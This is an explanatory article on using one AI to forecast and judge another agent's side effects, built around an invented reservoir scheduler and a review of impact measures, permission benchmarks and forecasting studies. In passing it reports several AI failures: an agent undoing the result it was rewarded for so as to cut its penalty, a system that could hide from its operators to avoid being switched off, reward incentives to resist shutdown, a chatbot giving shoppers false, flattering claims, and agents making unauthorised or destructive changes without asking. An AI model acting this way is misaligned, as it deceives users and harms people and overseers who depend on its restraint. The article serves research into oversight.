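# Using one AI system to evaluate the side effects and wider impacts of another

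## Why side effects are hard to judge, and how a second AI might help

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails, editing code or running machinery, often without a person approving each step. An agent can do exactly what its users asked and still cause changes that were not part of the task. These changes are side effects. Some affect only the user, such as a file lost during a clean-up. Others, called wider impacts, affect other people, institutions or the natural environment, and they often appear later.

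Since the late 2010s, researchers have proposed that one AI system could help people foresee and judge the side effects of another. The acting system is the AI whose plans or actions are in question. The evaluator forecasts, criticises or scores their consequences. The judge, either a person or a model standing in for one, gives the final verdict. The acting system may be more capable than the judge, and perhaps than the evaluator too.

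Consider an invented case. A hydropower company gives an AI the job of scheduling water releases from its reservoir, and asks it to raise revenue. The AI holds water back while electricity is cheap and releases it when prices peak. Revenue goes up by $2 million a year. Below the dam, the river now rises and falls every day. Fish may spawn in shallows that are dry by morning. Farmers may find the water too low to pump when their crops need it. The constant wetting and draining may loosen the riverbanks, and a reservoir that stays full for the evening peak has less room for a flood. (Extra wear on the company's own turbines would be a side effect too, but not a wider impact.)

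The company sees its $2 million in the first year's accounts. A decline in the fish might take several spawning seasons to stand out from ordinary variation. The loss of flood safety might go unnoticed for decades, until a storm is severe enough to reveal it.

### An objective that leaves things out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early and simple account of why this happens in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. Going round the vase takes time, and breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so a robot that is working properly will probably break it.

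Adding a penalty for breaking the vase would protect the vase, but the system could still short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and no designer can list every possible disruption in advance. A reward based on one feature of a large environment gives no value to the others, so a tiny gain on the task can justify a large amount of damage elsewhere. If draining the shallows earns the hydropower company another ten dollars, an objective based only on revenue favours draining them.

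Amodei and colleagues suggested that the designer had in mind something closer to "do the task, within the limits of common sense", which is very hard to write as a formula. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. But they also acknowledged that there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. The aim is to avoid what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. So besides measuring how much the river has changed, an evaluator needs some account of who depends on it and for what.

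The robot with the vase was a thought experiment. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four traits that make real systems more agent-like, all of which the reservoir scheduler has: freedom over how to reach a goal, direct effects on the world with no human in between, pursuit of a measurable objective, and planning over long periods.

Chan and colleagues were especially concerned with harms that are delayed and systemic, meaning embedded throughout a society. Such harms can come from decisions that look trivial individually. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. A reviewer would see no reason to investigate a single recommended rent or a single night's water release.

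### Learning from human approval

Even if people cannot write down everything they care about, they may still recognise good behaviour when they see it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), long the main way of fitting language models to what users want, is based on this idea. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and use them to train a separate reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores.

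With the reward model, people do not have to rate every attempt, since a system in training may make far more attempts than anyone could read. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that another advantage is that people only have to judge results. The learning algorithm works out which of many earlier actions produced a good result, so people can in principle train a system to do things they could not do themselves.

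The same researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, hoped that this would deal with side effects as well. If people mark down plans that damage a river, the reward model should learn to do the same. They argued that a suitable reward function exists, because one could reward the agent only for courses of action that avoid the unwanted behaviour. This does not guarantee that a reward model can learn that function from human feedback. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe reward models at OpenAI that learn from millions of human judgements and can still pick up behaviours that their developers do not fully understand.

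There is a more basic difficulty. The method assumes that the person giving feedback can tell whether the result was good. Leike and colleagues listed reasons why an unaided person might fail to:

- The outcome may be extremely technical, as with a program in machine code.
- It may be highly complex, like a company's computer network or a folded protein.
- It may be high-dimensional, meaning that it consists of too many separate quantities for anyone to take in. Their example is the activity inside a neural network.
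- Its effects may be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an existing ecosystem.

The gene example bears most directly on wider impacts. On the day the gene is released, there is almost nothing to see. It may die out, or it may spread and change what other species eat, so a rater who scores it that day is guessing. More time and closer inspection would help a rater judge the machine code, but they would not help with the gene because its consequences have not happened yet.

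Amodei and colleagues had already described how the training signal misses side effects under these conditions. The designer cares how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours, but it is only practical to train on something like whether the user seems happy on first seeing it. A broken socket behind the desk would lower the robot's score after the close inspection but wouldn't affect the score used in training.

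In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a version of this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. To train the first chatbot, a larger language model played the customer and stated its preferences right after the conversation, before learning whether the purchase was any good. A second chatbot was trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots.

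Users rated the first chatbot 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding what to buy, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their requirement. Their regret rate was 64%, compared with 23% for users of the second chatbot. Liang and colleagues also scored the purchases, giving −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a good price. The first chatbot's users averaged −0.16, worse than if they had bought nothing.

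This happens because an early rating measures what the rater expects to happen, and the AI's own words help form that expectation. So training on such ratings rewards the AI for being optimistic. In one example, the chatbot said two products had 8K resolution, which the customer had asked for, but neither did.

This case was easier to judge than the reservoir. The truth came out within minutes, checking it only meant looking up a product feature, and the person who gave the rating also suffered the loss. The farmers below the dam do not rate the scheduler, because its user is the power company, which has every reason to be satisfied.

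### The proposal, and the assumption under it

The proposal is to have a second AI help the person judging side effects. Before the company adopts a new release schedule, this evaluator traces its likely consequences, picks out the ones that matter and presents them in a form that a person can examine. This is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not judge unaided. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, people use AI helpers to evaluate the next, more capable AI. In debate, two AIs argue before a judge.

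Using a second AI as an evaluator relies on an assumption that Leike and colleagues stated openly, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. BlueDot's *What is recursive reward modelling*, an introduction for general readers, compares this to an Olympic sprint, where anyone can see who won even though hardly anyone can run that fast. The usual explanation, given in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), for example, is that producing a solution means searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking means looking at one candidate.

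Computer science has clearer examples. One is the problem of finding a round trip on a road map that visits every town exactly once. With known methods, this can take time that grows exponentially with the number of towns, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip by following it and ticking off the towns.

Leike and colleagues noted an exception for questions with very few possible answers, such as "Will this schedule harm the fish?" A bare "no" is as hard to check as the question was to answer. They argued that the advantage returns if the judge also demands an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to come up with. That argument is reasonable, and much of the case for an evaluator depends on it.

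The assumption looks much weaker for long-run consequences. The map has everything needed to check the round trip, and the crowd can see who wins the sprint. But a reservoir's release schedule doesn't show how the river will respond. To evaluate the schedule's long-run effects, someone has to predict that response, which may well be harder than writing the schedule. The scheduler needs electricity prices and the volume of the reservoir, while the evaluator needs to know about fish, soil, farming and rare storms.

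Even finished work can be hard to check. *VeriHarness* (2026) notes that the reports and spreadsheets AI agents now produce take substantial effort to assess, and that existing checks often rely on a model's prior beliefs instead of evidence from the environment. A reviewer can at least compare a spreadsheet with its source files, but no records exist yet for a spawning season five years away. Past seasons and similar rivers offer some evidence, but someone has to argue that they are comparable.

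*Rubric Curriculum RL* acknowledges that where no exact check exists, choosing options by an evaluator's verdict improves them on average but does not guarantee that any one is right. That is good enough for creative writing, the setting in which the paper makes this argument, but less reassuring when an error could cause a flood. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), tools of every sort, including AI assistants, raise the limit on what people can verify but do not remove it.

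Side effects are also hard to judge because an evaluator's report may leave out the important one. If the report wrongly predicts bank erosion, a reader can dispute the prediction, but if it never mentions the farmers, there is no claim to dispute. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists that were supposed to contain every correct answer, and found that language models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

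The same models were much better at judging items one by one than at writing out the full list. On word lists where the researchers could compute the complete answer, the largest model scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing, on a scale where 1 means no wrong items and none missing. The tests covered only word lists and programming problems, and most didn't let the models reason before answering. Reasoning closed the gap in a test where a compact rule defined the set, but that result may not carry over to side effects, since no compact rule defines everything that depends on a river.

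An evaluator can still be useful. If it warns that a particular gravel bed dries out below a certain flow, a biologist can go and look. Some claims about consequences can be broken into similarly checkable pieces, and for those the old assumption holds up reasonably well. It is still unclear how much of a wider impact consists of such pieces, and who would notice if one were missing.

### What an evaluator would need, and where things stand

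Using an evaluator for the reservoir involves several tasks. Somebody must decide which effects count, and whether a farmer's inconvenience matters at all against $2 million. The evaluator must forecast what a schedule will lead to. A judge who cannot verify the forecast alone then needs help assessing it, whether from the trained helpers of recursive reward modelling or from a debate. The verdict must affect what the scheduler does, either by blocking or revising tonight's release or by serving as a training signal that changes which schedules the AI proposes next year. Somebody also has to test the evaluator, which may share the scheduler's blind spots. Anyone relying on this arrangement needs to know how much of it the evidence supports, since most experiments so far use short digital tasks, simulated outcomes or questions with known answers.

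AI developers already ask their models to take side effects into account. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies this to agents that must fill in the details of vague instructions themselves. A separate evaluator would be one way to check whether models follow this guidance.

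As of 2026, nearly all frontier developers test their models' capabilities, but research on how those models affect society is much less developed. The effects spread through many people and institutions at once, and researchers struggle to describe them with confidence even after they occur, let alone forecast them.

Although that science is still immature, developers already use AI inside their own companies to supervise other AI, including in safety evaluations. This makes it harder for their staff to understand whether the supervision works, and there is still no reliable way to verify that the supervising model is trustworthy.

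## Deciding which effects count

An evaluator needs a standard for which effects are objectionable before it can object to a release schedule. One option is an impact measure, which compares the world after an action with a baseline and penalises the difference. Another is a permission boundary, which lists the changes the acting system may make and treats any other change as a violation. The evaluator can also rely on people's judgements of harm, which it learns from examples or reads in a written policy. It can reach quite different verdicts on the reservoir depending on which standard it uses.

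### Impact measures

The attraction of an impact measure is that nobody has to list in advance everything that might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave such measures a common form. At each step $t$, the acting system receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $d$ measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. With a sensible $\beta$, a robot will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for the broken eggs, but it won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

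Their own measure, relative reachability, penalises an action for putting future states out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

$R(x; y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the system is already at $y$, 0 if it can never get there, and usually in between if getting there takes time. The formula averages the loss of reachability compared with the baseline over all possible states, counting any gain as zero. Simpler earlier measures depended only on whether the system could return to the baseline, so they gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

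Suppose a model of the river records, among other things, whether there are any fish. If a new schedule permanently wipes them out, the half of all states that contain fish become unreachable, and the penalty, ignoring travel time, is 0.5. If the model instead records fish stocks on a scale from 0 to 9, nine tenths of the states become unreachable and the penalty is 0.9. The fish are gone in both cases, so the penalty for losing them depends partly on how the designer chose to describe the river.

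Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, each representing something the system might be asked to pursue. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward of type $i$ that the system could go on to collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, counting later rewards for less. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these amounts compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

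$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

The system then receives its ordinary reward $R$ less a multiple of this penalty, which Turner and colleagues divided by a scale so that the units of the auxiliary rewards would not matter:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}, \qquad \text{Scale} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

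In an example with three auxiliary goals (watering the fields, sustaining the fish and leaving room for a flood), the scheduler could score 10 on each if it did nothing now. If tonight's release changes those scores to 7, 6 and 11, the penalty is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the scale is the sum of the do-nothing scores, 30. The scheduler loses 8/30 of $\lambda$, the number that sets how cautious it should be.

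Turner and colleagues penalised gains, such as the improvement from 10 to 11, as well as losses, because a system can gain ability by avoiding correction. If doing nothing would let its operators switch it off, then hiding from them increases what it can achieve on almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that gain.

Auxiliary goals can work even when they are generated at random. In one test, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. They concluded that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to be correlated with its ability to achieve others. This is the best argument for impact measures, since it suggests that a designer could protect things without knowing what they are. But the tests took place in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent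 moves one square at a time.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) started from a reason why side effects matter, which is that somebody may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. Their agent earns a bonus for staying able to do so:

$$\text{Bonus} = \beta \, D \sum_i F(i) \, V_i$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task will be task $i$, and $V_i$ is how well the agent could do that task from the current state. $D$ is 1 once the current task has ended and a smaller constant before that. Breaking a vase lowers the bonus because the agent can no longer put flowers in it as part of a later task.

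This version gave the agent a reason to meddle. In a toy sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, since an eaten dish is useless for later tasks. The researchers then added an imaginary second agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, and changed the value of each task to

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}\big]$$

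$N_i$ is the number of steps that task $i$ would take from the real state $s_T$ or the default state $s'_T$, whichever is slower, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, so slower tasks are worth less. Using the slower state means the agent earns nothing for preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. In the sushi test, the agent left the sushi alone. When nothing in the environment happens by chance, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

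### Compared with what?

All of these measures depend on the baseline, and every obvious choice gives bad results in some cases. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the system started work. If the company switched on its scheduler in May, the evaluator using this baseline would penalise the scheduler for the river's natural fall in late summer, and the scheduler could reduce its penalty by holding the river at its May level all year.

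Comparing with a world in which the system never acted avoids this but leads to offsetting. In one gridworld, an agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt that was about to smash it. It collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase was broken in the comparison world. A scheduler meant to hold back a flood could similarly reduce its penalty by releasing the water onto the town afterwards.

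Turner and colleagues therefore restarted the comparison at every step, using what would happen if the system did nothing now as the baseline. The system is then penalized for each change once and gains nothing by undoing it. But some changes should be undone. Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. After that, the baseline includes the vase breaking, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. A scheduler that had lowered the river overnight would likewise have no incentive to raise it again before the fish eggs dried out.

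One proposal is to run the comparison from the beginning and discourage offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) objected that an agent that keeps collecting reward has a reason to resist shutdown, and that many tasks, such as scheduling a reservoir, have no finished state. They considered offsetting an unsolved problem.

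### Why a river is harder than a gridworld

For the reservoir, "doing nothing" has no clear meaning. If the gates stay shut, the river dries up, and if they stay open, the reservoir empties. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if it does nothing. They thought designers would have to find safe baselines for such continuous tasks before using impact measures on them. The company could use last year's schedule as its baseline, but then the evaluator would overlook any damage that schedule was already doing.

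A measure of total change also penalises ordinary behaviour, because in a sensitive environment almost any action eventually changes almost everything, including chance events such as the weather. Better forecasting makes this worse, because a system that can trace more consequences is penalised for more of them. Designers can lower the penalty until the system starts to act, but Lindner and colleagues warned that they might find no useful setting between one where the system does nothing and one where it causes damage.

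The exact calculations are also too large to be practical. Exact relative reachability compares every state with every other, which Krakovna and colleagues said was not feasible beyond gridworlds. The exact future-tasks method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version could run on the puzzle, but its agent caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the method's bonus.

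Even with unlimited computing power, a measure of how much changes would not show whether the change was bad. Lindner and colleagues imagined a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The AI may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Similarly, a large release of water that imitates a spring flood might help the fish below the dam, while a small reduction in flow at the wrong time might kill their eggs. A designer can correct for this by giving each effect a value, but that requires the list of important things that impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

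*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods also presuppose a model that already contains the people affected, and that they measure the agent's options rather than those people's. The scheduler can still deliver almost any flow tomorrow, so its options have hardly changed, but a farmer who can no longer predict when there will be enough water to pump has lost an important option.

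Part of the idea also works outside gridworlds. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied the penalty from attainable utility preservation to scores from five AI evaluators. In one text game, this cut the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the game score. Their method assumes that a harmless default action is always available, and they say it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which would include the reservoir's once-in-decades flood.

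### Permission boundaries

Checking permission is much simpler, because it requires only a record of what the acting system did and a list of what it was allowed to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The paper defines collateral damage as

$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{explicit} \cup A_{implicit})$$

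$W(\tau)$ is the set of changes that the agent made during a run $\tau$. $A_{explicit}$ contains the changes that the user authorised, and $A_{implicit}$ contains a few bookkeeping changes, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. Collateral damage is every change in $W(\tau)$ that is in neither of these two sets.

In one task, the agent has to reply to a client's complaint about a software fault that also has a support ticket. Four of the 11 models tested also commented on the ticket without being asked. The checker detects this by replaying the recorded changes and comparing them with the list. The check uses no AI judgement, so repeating it on the same record gives the same answer.

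Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, one for each model on each task. They also made them in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, and a test of task success alone would have passed all of those runs. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

Ambiguous requests account for most of the problem. In 45 of the tasks the user's meaning was unclear, for instance because two emails matched the description of the one to forward. The instructions told agents to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they made a change without asking. These tasks have no success conditions, so the checker counts their goals as met. Without them, the 12.8% falls to 4.1%, so agents do sometimes overstep when the request is clear, but much less often than the overall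 figure suggests.

SABench measures whether a change was permitted, not whether it caused harm. An unnecessary comment on an internal ticket and an email to the wrong customer both count as violations. If only changes visible outside the organisation counted, the overall rate would be 7.6%. People also disagree about what a request permits. Three reviewers judged whether 106 possible changes were permitted, without knowing the checker's verdicts, and reached no majority for either yes or no on 28 of them. They agreed with the checker on 72 of the other 78.

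A related test, *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), takes some account of what an action does. Kovalenko and Redchych labelled the 128 functions in a widely used test of whether models can operate software tools. They ran each function in a simulator and found that 49 could change something. They called a change destructive if it could not be undone or reached a third party, for example by deleting data, moving money or acting in the physical world.

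Two people and two language models then applied this definition separately, and all four agreed on 38 of the 49 functions. On three others, both people disagreed with both models. Only the people labeled deleting an empty folder as destructive, and only the models labeled filing a support ticket that way. Kovalenko and Redchych counted a function as destructive if any of the four did.

The choice of labels hardly affected the ranking of models, but it greatly affected how much damage they appeared to do. One model, Claude Haiku 5.5, took 70 unrequested destructive actions according to one person's labels and 201 according to the combined list. With the combined list, the leading model's success rate on the basic tasks fell from 77% to 62.5% once such actions counted as failures. Models rarely asked before acting, even when a simulated user could answer. Out of 712 conversations that required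 a destructive action, no model completed more than six with every such action confirmed.

For the reservoir, the list of permitted changes might come from the company's operating licence, which would set a minimum flow and limit how fast the flow may change. Software could instantly check every gate movement against those limits. But if the limits allow the river to rise and fall every day, those changes will pass the check even if they kill many fish.

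### Human judgements, and whose interests count

Whoever wrote those limits presumably had some view about fish, farms and floods. An evaluator can also use such views directly. It can learn them from people's ratings of many schedules, as a reward model does, or it can apply a written policy such as "keep the spawning beds under water from October to March", which a blocking system could enforce. A written policy is easier for people to read and dispute, but a reward model might handle situations that the policy's writers never thought of, if it generalises well.

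Krakovna and colleagues argued that how well an agent learns to avoid side effects in general depends on how varied its training situations are, and they expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable than learning. But they also suggested using human feedback to decide how much each state should matter. The chemical plant example suggests that an impact measure needs such feedback, or something like it.

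In their proposal for reward modelling, Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose feedback to use, which they called part of the "preference payload", along with how to trade off different people's preferences and when an agent should disobey. They argued that their method would work with any ethical framework, given enough feedback, and considered only one agent serving one user. That is a reasonable way to start on the technical problem, but it leaves out the main difficulty in evaluating wider impacts. A reward model trained on feedback from the power company's managers could predict their approval perfectly without accounting for the effects on the farmers.

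Even after asking everyone affected, an evaluator must decide how to weigh their interests. Suppose the schedule earns the company $2 million a year, costs 40 farms $20,000 each, and closes a fishery that brings 15 families a total of $300,000. The gains exceed the losses by $900,000, so an evaluator that adds up money would approve the schedule. One that lets any group veto the loss of its livelihood would reject it. So would one that goes by majority vote, unless the vote includes 100,000 electricity customers who each save a few dollars. Better forecasts would not resolve this disagreement, because the evaluators already agree on the facts. All three also leave out the fish and the people who will live below the dam in fifty years.

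The evaluator can partly address this by listing the affected groups before judging anything, perhaps with a language model drafting the list, and then reporting the effects on each group separately. If the evaluator reports nothing about the farmers, readers will see a blank next to their name. Readers can also see who loses when the company gains, without first accepting a formula for combining the effects, and the company knows whom to consult. The list still doesn't settle how much weight to give each group's losses.

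Its value also depends on its coverage, and language models are better at judging the items on a list than at noticing what is missing. Djaffal and colleagues tested a related skill by having five language models turn written situations into formal models of who can act and what may follow. For nine simple games with a reference version, 134 of the 135 results passed a check that they were sound and would run, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The main error was adding things that did not belong, though a formal model can also run with a participant missing. The researchers have designed a further check, in which people mark what a formal model of each situation must include, but they have not yet carried it out. The games are also far simpler than a real setting such as a river valley, because they have only a few players.

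### Permitted harm and harmless violations

The scheduler could keep to its licence and still dry out the gravel where the fish spawn. A permission check would pass every release. An impact measure would catch the damage only if its model included the fish and covered a long enough period. People rating the schedule might also miss the damage, because the fish would still be there when they gave their ratings.

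Suppose the scheduler foresees a sharp rise in the river and emails the farmers to move their pumps, although nobody has authorised it to contact anyone. Under SABench's definition, this is externally visible collateral damage, even though the farmers would probably be grateful. An impact measure might also penalise the email if it penalises every departure from what would otherwise have happened, including the rescue of the pumps.

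A permission check is still worth running, because it takes little effort and gives a definite answer. For the rest, Lindner and colleagues suggested treating a high impact score as a reason to ask a person, instead of as an automatic penalty. That would suit the reservoir fairly well. If somebody predicted a large change in the river, a biologist and the farmers could say whether it looked like damage or recovery, but they would not hear about a change that nobody had predicted.

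## Forecasting what an action will lead to

Language models are trained on enormous numbers of news reports, histories and official inquiries, so they can usually write, with little compute, a plausible account of what might follow a new dam schedule or a new law. Finding out whether the account is right is much harder, partly because the evaluator has to predict what difference the action will make, not just what will happen after it.

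### Turning an answer into a graph of events

An early system of this kind, ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2023), used one language model to make up the results of an agent's actions and another to judge the risk. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When an agent tries to open a smart lock or transfer money, the first model writes the reply that the lock or bank might have sent, without contacting a real one. The second model then reads the whole record and scores how safely the agent behaved. In each of the 144 test cases, the user makes an innocent request that leaves out something important, so an agent that guesses may, for example, give the wrong person access to a house.

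Bonagiri and colleagues used ToolEmu to test whether agents would be safer if they could quit. They told 12 models to quit whenever the models could not rule out bad consequences. The average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Such scores are useful for comparing agents, but they don't measure how often harm would occur in real use, because the simulator is designed to create situations in which an agent is likely to fail. The forecast also ends with the task, so ToolEmu might simulate the command that closes a dam's gates but not the effects on the river the following spring.

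Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tried to look further ahead. Their method starts from a piece of advice and works through what might happen if somebody followed it:

1. A model answers the user's request. Suppose the power company asks how to earn more from its dam, and the model recommends holding water back until the evening.
2. A forecasting model, which may be the same one, lists events that this advice could cause. It then lists what each of those events could cause, and so on, finishing each level before starting the next. The result is a graph, since one event can have several causes.
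3. The forecasting model tags each event with a likelihood (low, medium or high), a time frame (days, months or years) and a severity (low, medium or high). The search stops at a fixed depth, or earlier if every event on the latest level has a low likelihood.
4. The system ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps the top few. A model names the groups that each event would affect, such as small farmers, and describes how members of each group would be affected and what would worry them.
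5. The first model reads this feedback, along with a summary of the most important events, and rewrites its answer. The whole process can then start again.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model on the rewritten answers, so that it could give similar advice without running the simulation.

They argued that the forecasting model does not need good values, because it only has to work out what would follow. This division of labour is sensible but incomplete, since somebody's values still affect which events are listed and how severe each one looks. The stopping rule matters too. A flood that comes once in decades would get a low likelihood on any accurate estimate, so the search might stop before it considers the damage to houses downstream, and the ranking might drop the flood in favour of something milder and more probable.

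### What the tests measured

Sun and colleagues had a language model generate 100 prompts for one test, focusing on requests that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone acted on the answer. Human annotators checked the prompts. The method was over 20% better than other approaches at recognising the indirect harm. But the annotators worked partly from lists of consequences that a language model had drafted. If that model and the evaluator both missed a consequence, the annotators might have missed it too, and the omission would not have lowered the evaluator's score.

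The other tests used three existing collections of safety prompts, with 100 prompts from each. A further model, GPT-4o, compared the revised answers with answers from rival methods and chose a winner or declared a tie. The method won most of these comparisons:

| Rival method | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 95% | 83% | 61% |
| Choosing the best of several answers | 95% | 77% | 52% |
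| Debate among several models | 92% | 76% | 54% |

In these runs, a small model called Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored wrote the answers and GPT-4o-mini did the forecasting. The method also won at least half of the comparisons in each collection when GPT-4o-mini did both. The lowest win rates were on WildGuardMix, where users often bury a harmful request in a long story.

These collections contain many openly harmful requests. In one published example, the user asks for a good way to frame somebody for a serious crime, and recognizing that harm doesn't require forecasting years ahead. So the high win rates mostly show that thinking about consequences makes a model with weak safeguards more cautious. They are only weak evidence that the method can find a delayed harm in an ordinary business plan.

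None of these tests compared the projected events with real outcomes. The closest is a single case that Sun and colleagues based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars detected official tests and cut their emissions only during them. They removed the names and dates and asked for help building software that would do this. The forecasting model predicted an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised strongly against the plan. But the scandal is so well known that a model could recognise it without the names, and any competent lawyer would have predicted the investigation. A single case chosen in hindsight also cannot show how often the method would raise false alarms.

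Sun and colleagues looked for mistakes in the projected sequences and found that 71.6% of the errors were causal inconsistencies and 1.4% were errors of fact. These percentages don't show how common errors were overall. The large share of causal errors still matters, because cause and effect is what an evaluator of side effects most needs to get right.

Even a good forecast may not improve the answer. One user was planning to rob a convenience store and asked how long to keep a cousin waiting in the car. The forecasting model correctly identified groups that the robbery would harm. The revised answer urged the user to reconsider, but then recommended keeping the cousin waiting for as short a time as possible.

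### How small errors add up along a chain

Sun and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not model how uncertain each step is. An evaluator that gave numbers instead of tags could multiply them along a chain. Suppose that the new schedule brings a 0.3 probability of very low flow in spring. If the flow is that low, the probability that spawning fails is 0.5, and if spawning fails, the probability that the fishery closes is 0.4. The probability of the whole chain is

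$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.06$$

A company might accept a 6% risk for $2 million a year. But suppose each estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5. The true values are then 0.45, 0.75 and 0.6, and the result is

$$0.45 \times 0.75 \times 0.6 \approx 0.20$$

The risk is now one in five, more than three times the original figure, although none of the three estimates was far off. A biologist reading the report might struggle to say whether the chance of failed spawning was 0.5 or 0.75. With six steps instead of three, the same error at each step would make the final figure too low by a factor of about 11.

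Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but these estimates may well err in the same direction because the same model makes them all, perhaps from one over-optimistic description of the river. If all three were too high by a factor of 1.5, the true figure would be just under 0.02.

The calculation also covers only one route to closure. Even if spawning succeeds, the fishery could close because young fish get stranded when the gates shut. An evaluator that follows only one route will understate the total risk, but there are soon too many routes to check them all. If every event has five possible consequences, the fourth level of the graph contains 625 events.

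### How well AI predicts events

Forecasting contests give some idea of how accurate the individual estimates might be. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best models 0.017 points behind the superforecasters, a gap of about a year's progress, and estimated that the models would match them in November 2026.

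AI systems seem to have caught up sooner. In July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since used a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions.

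Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and on those the systems can see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that specialises in human forecasting, points out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) recalculated the results in August and found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price after allowing for the number of tests, so the result doesn't show that people are better. But an evaluator forecasting whether a particular river's fish will survive would have no market price to use.

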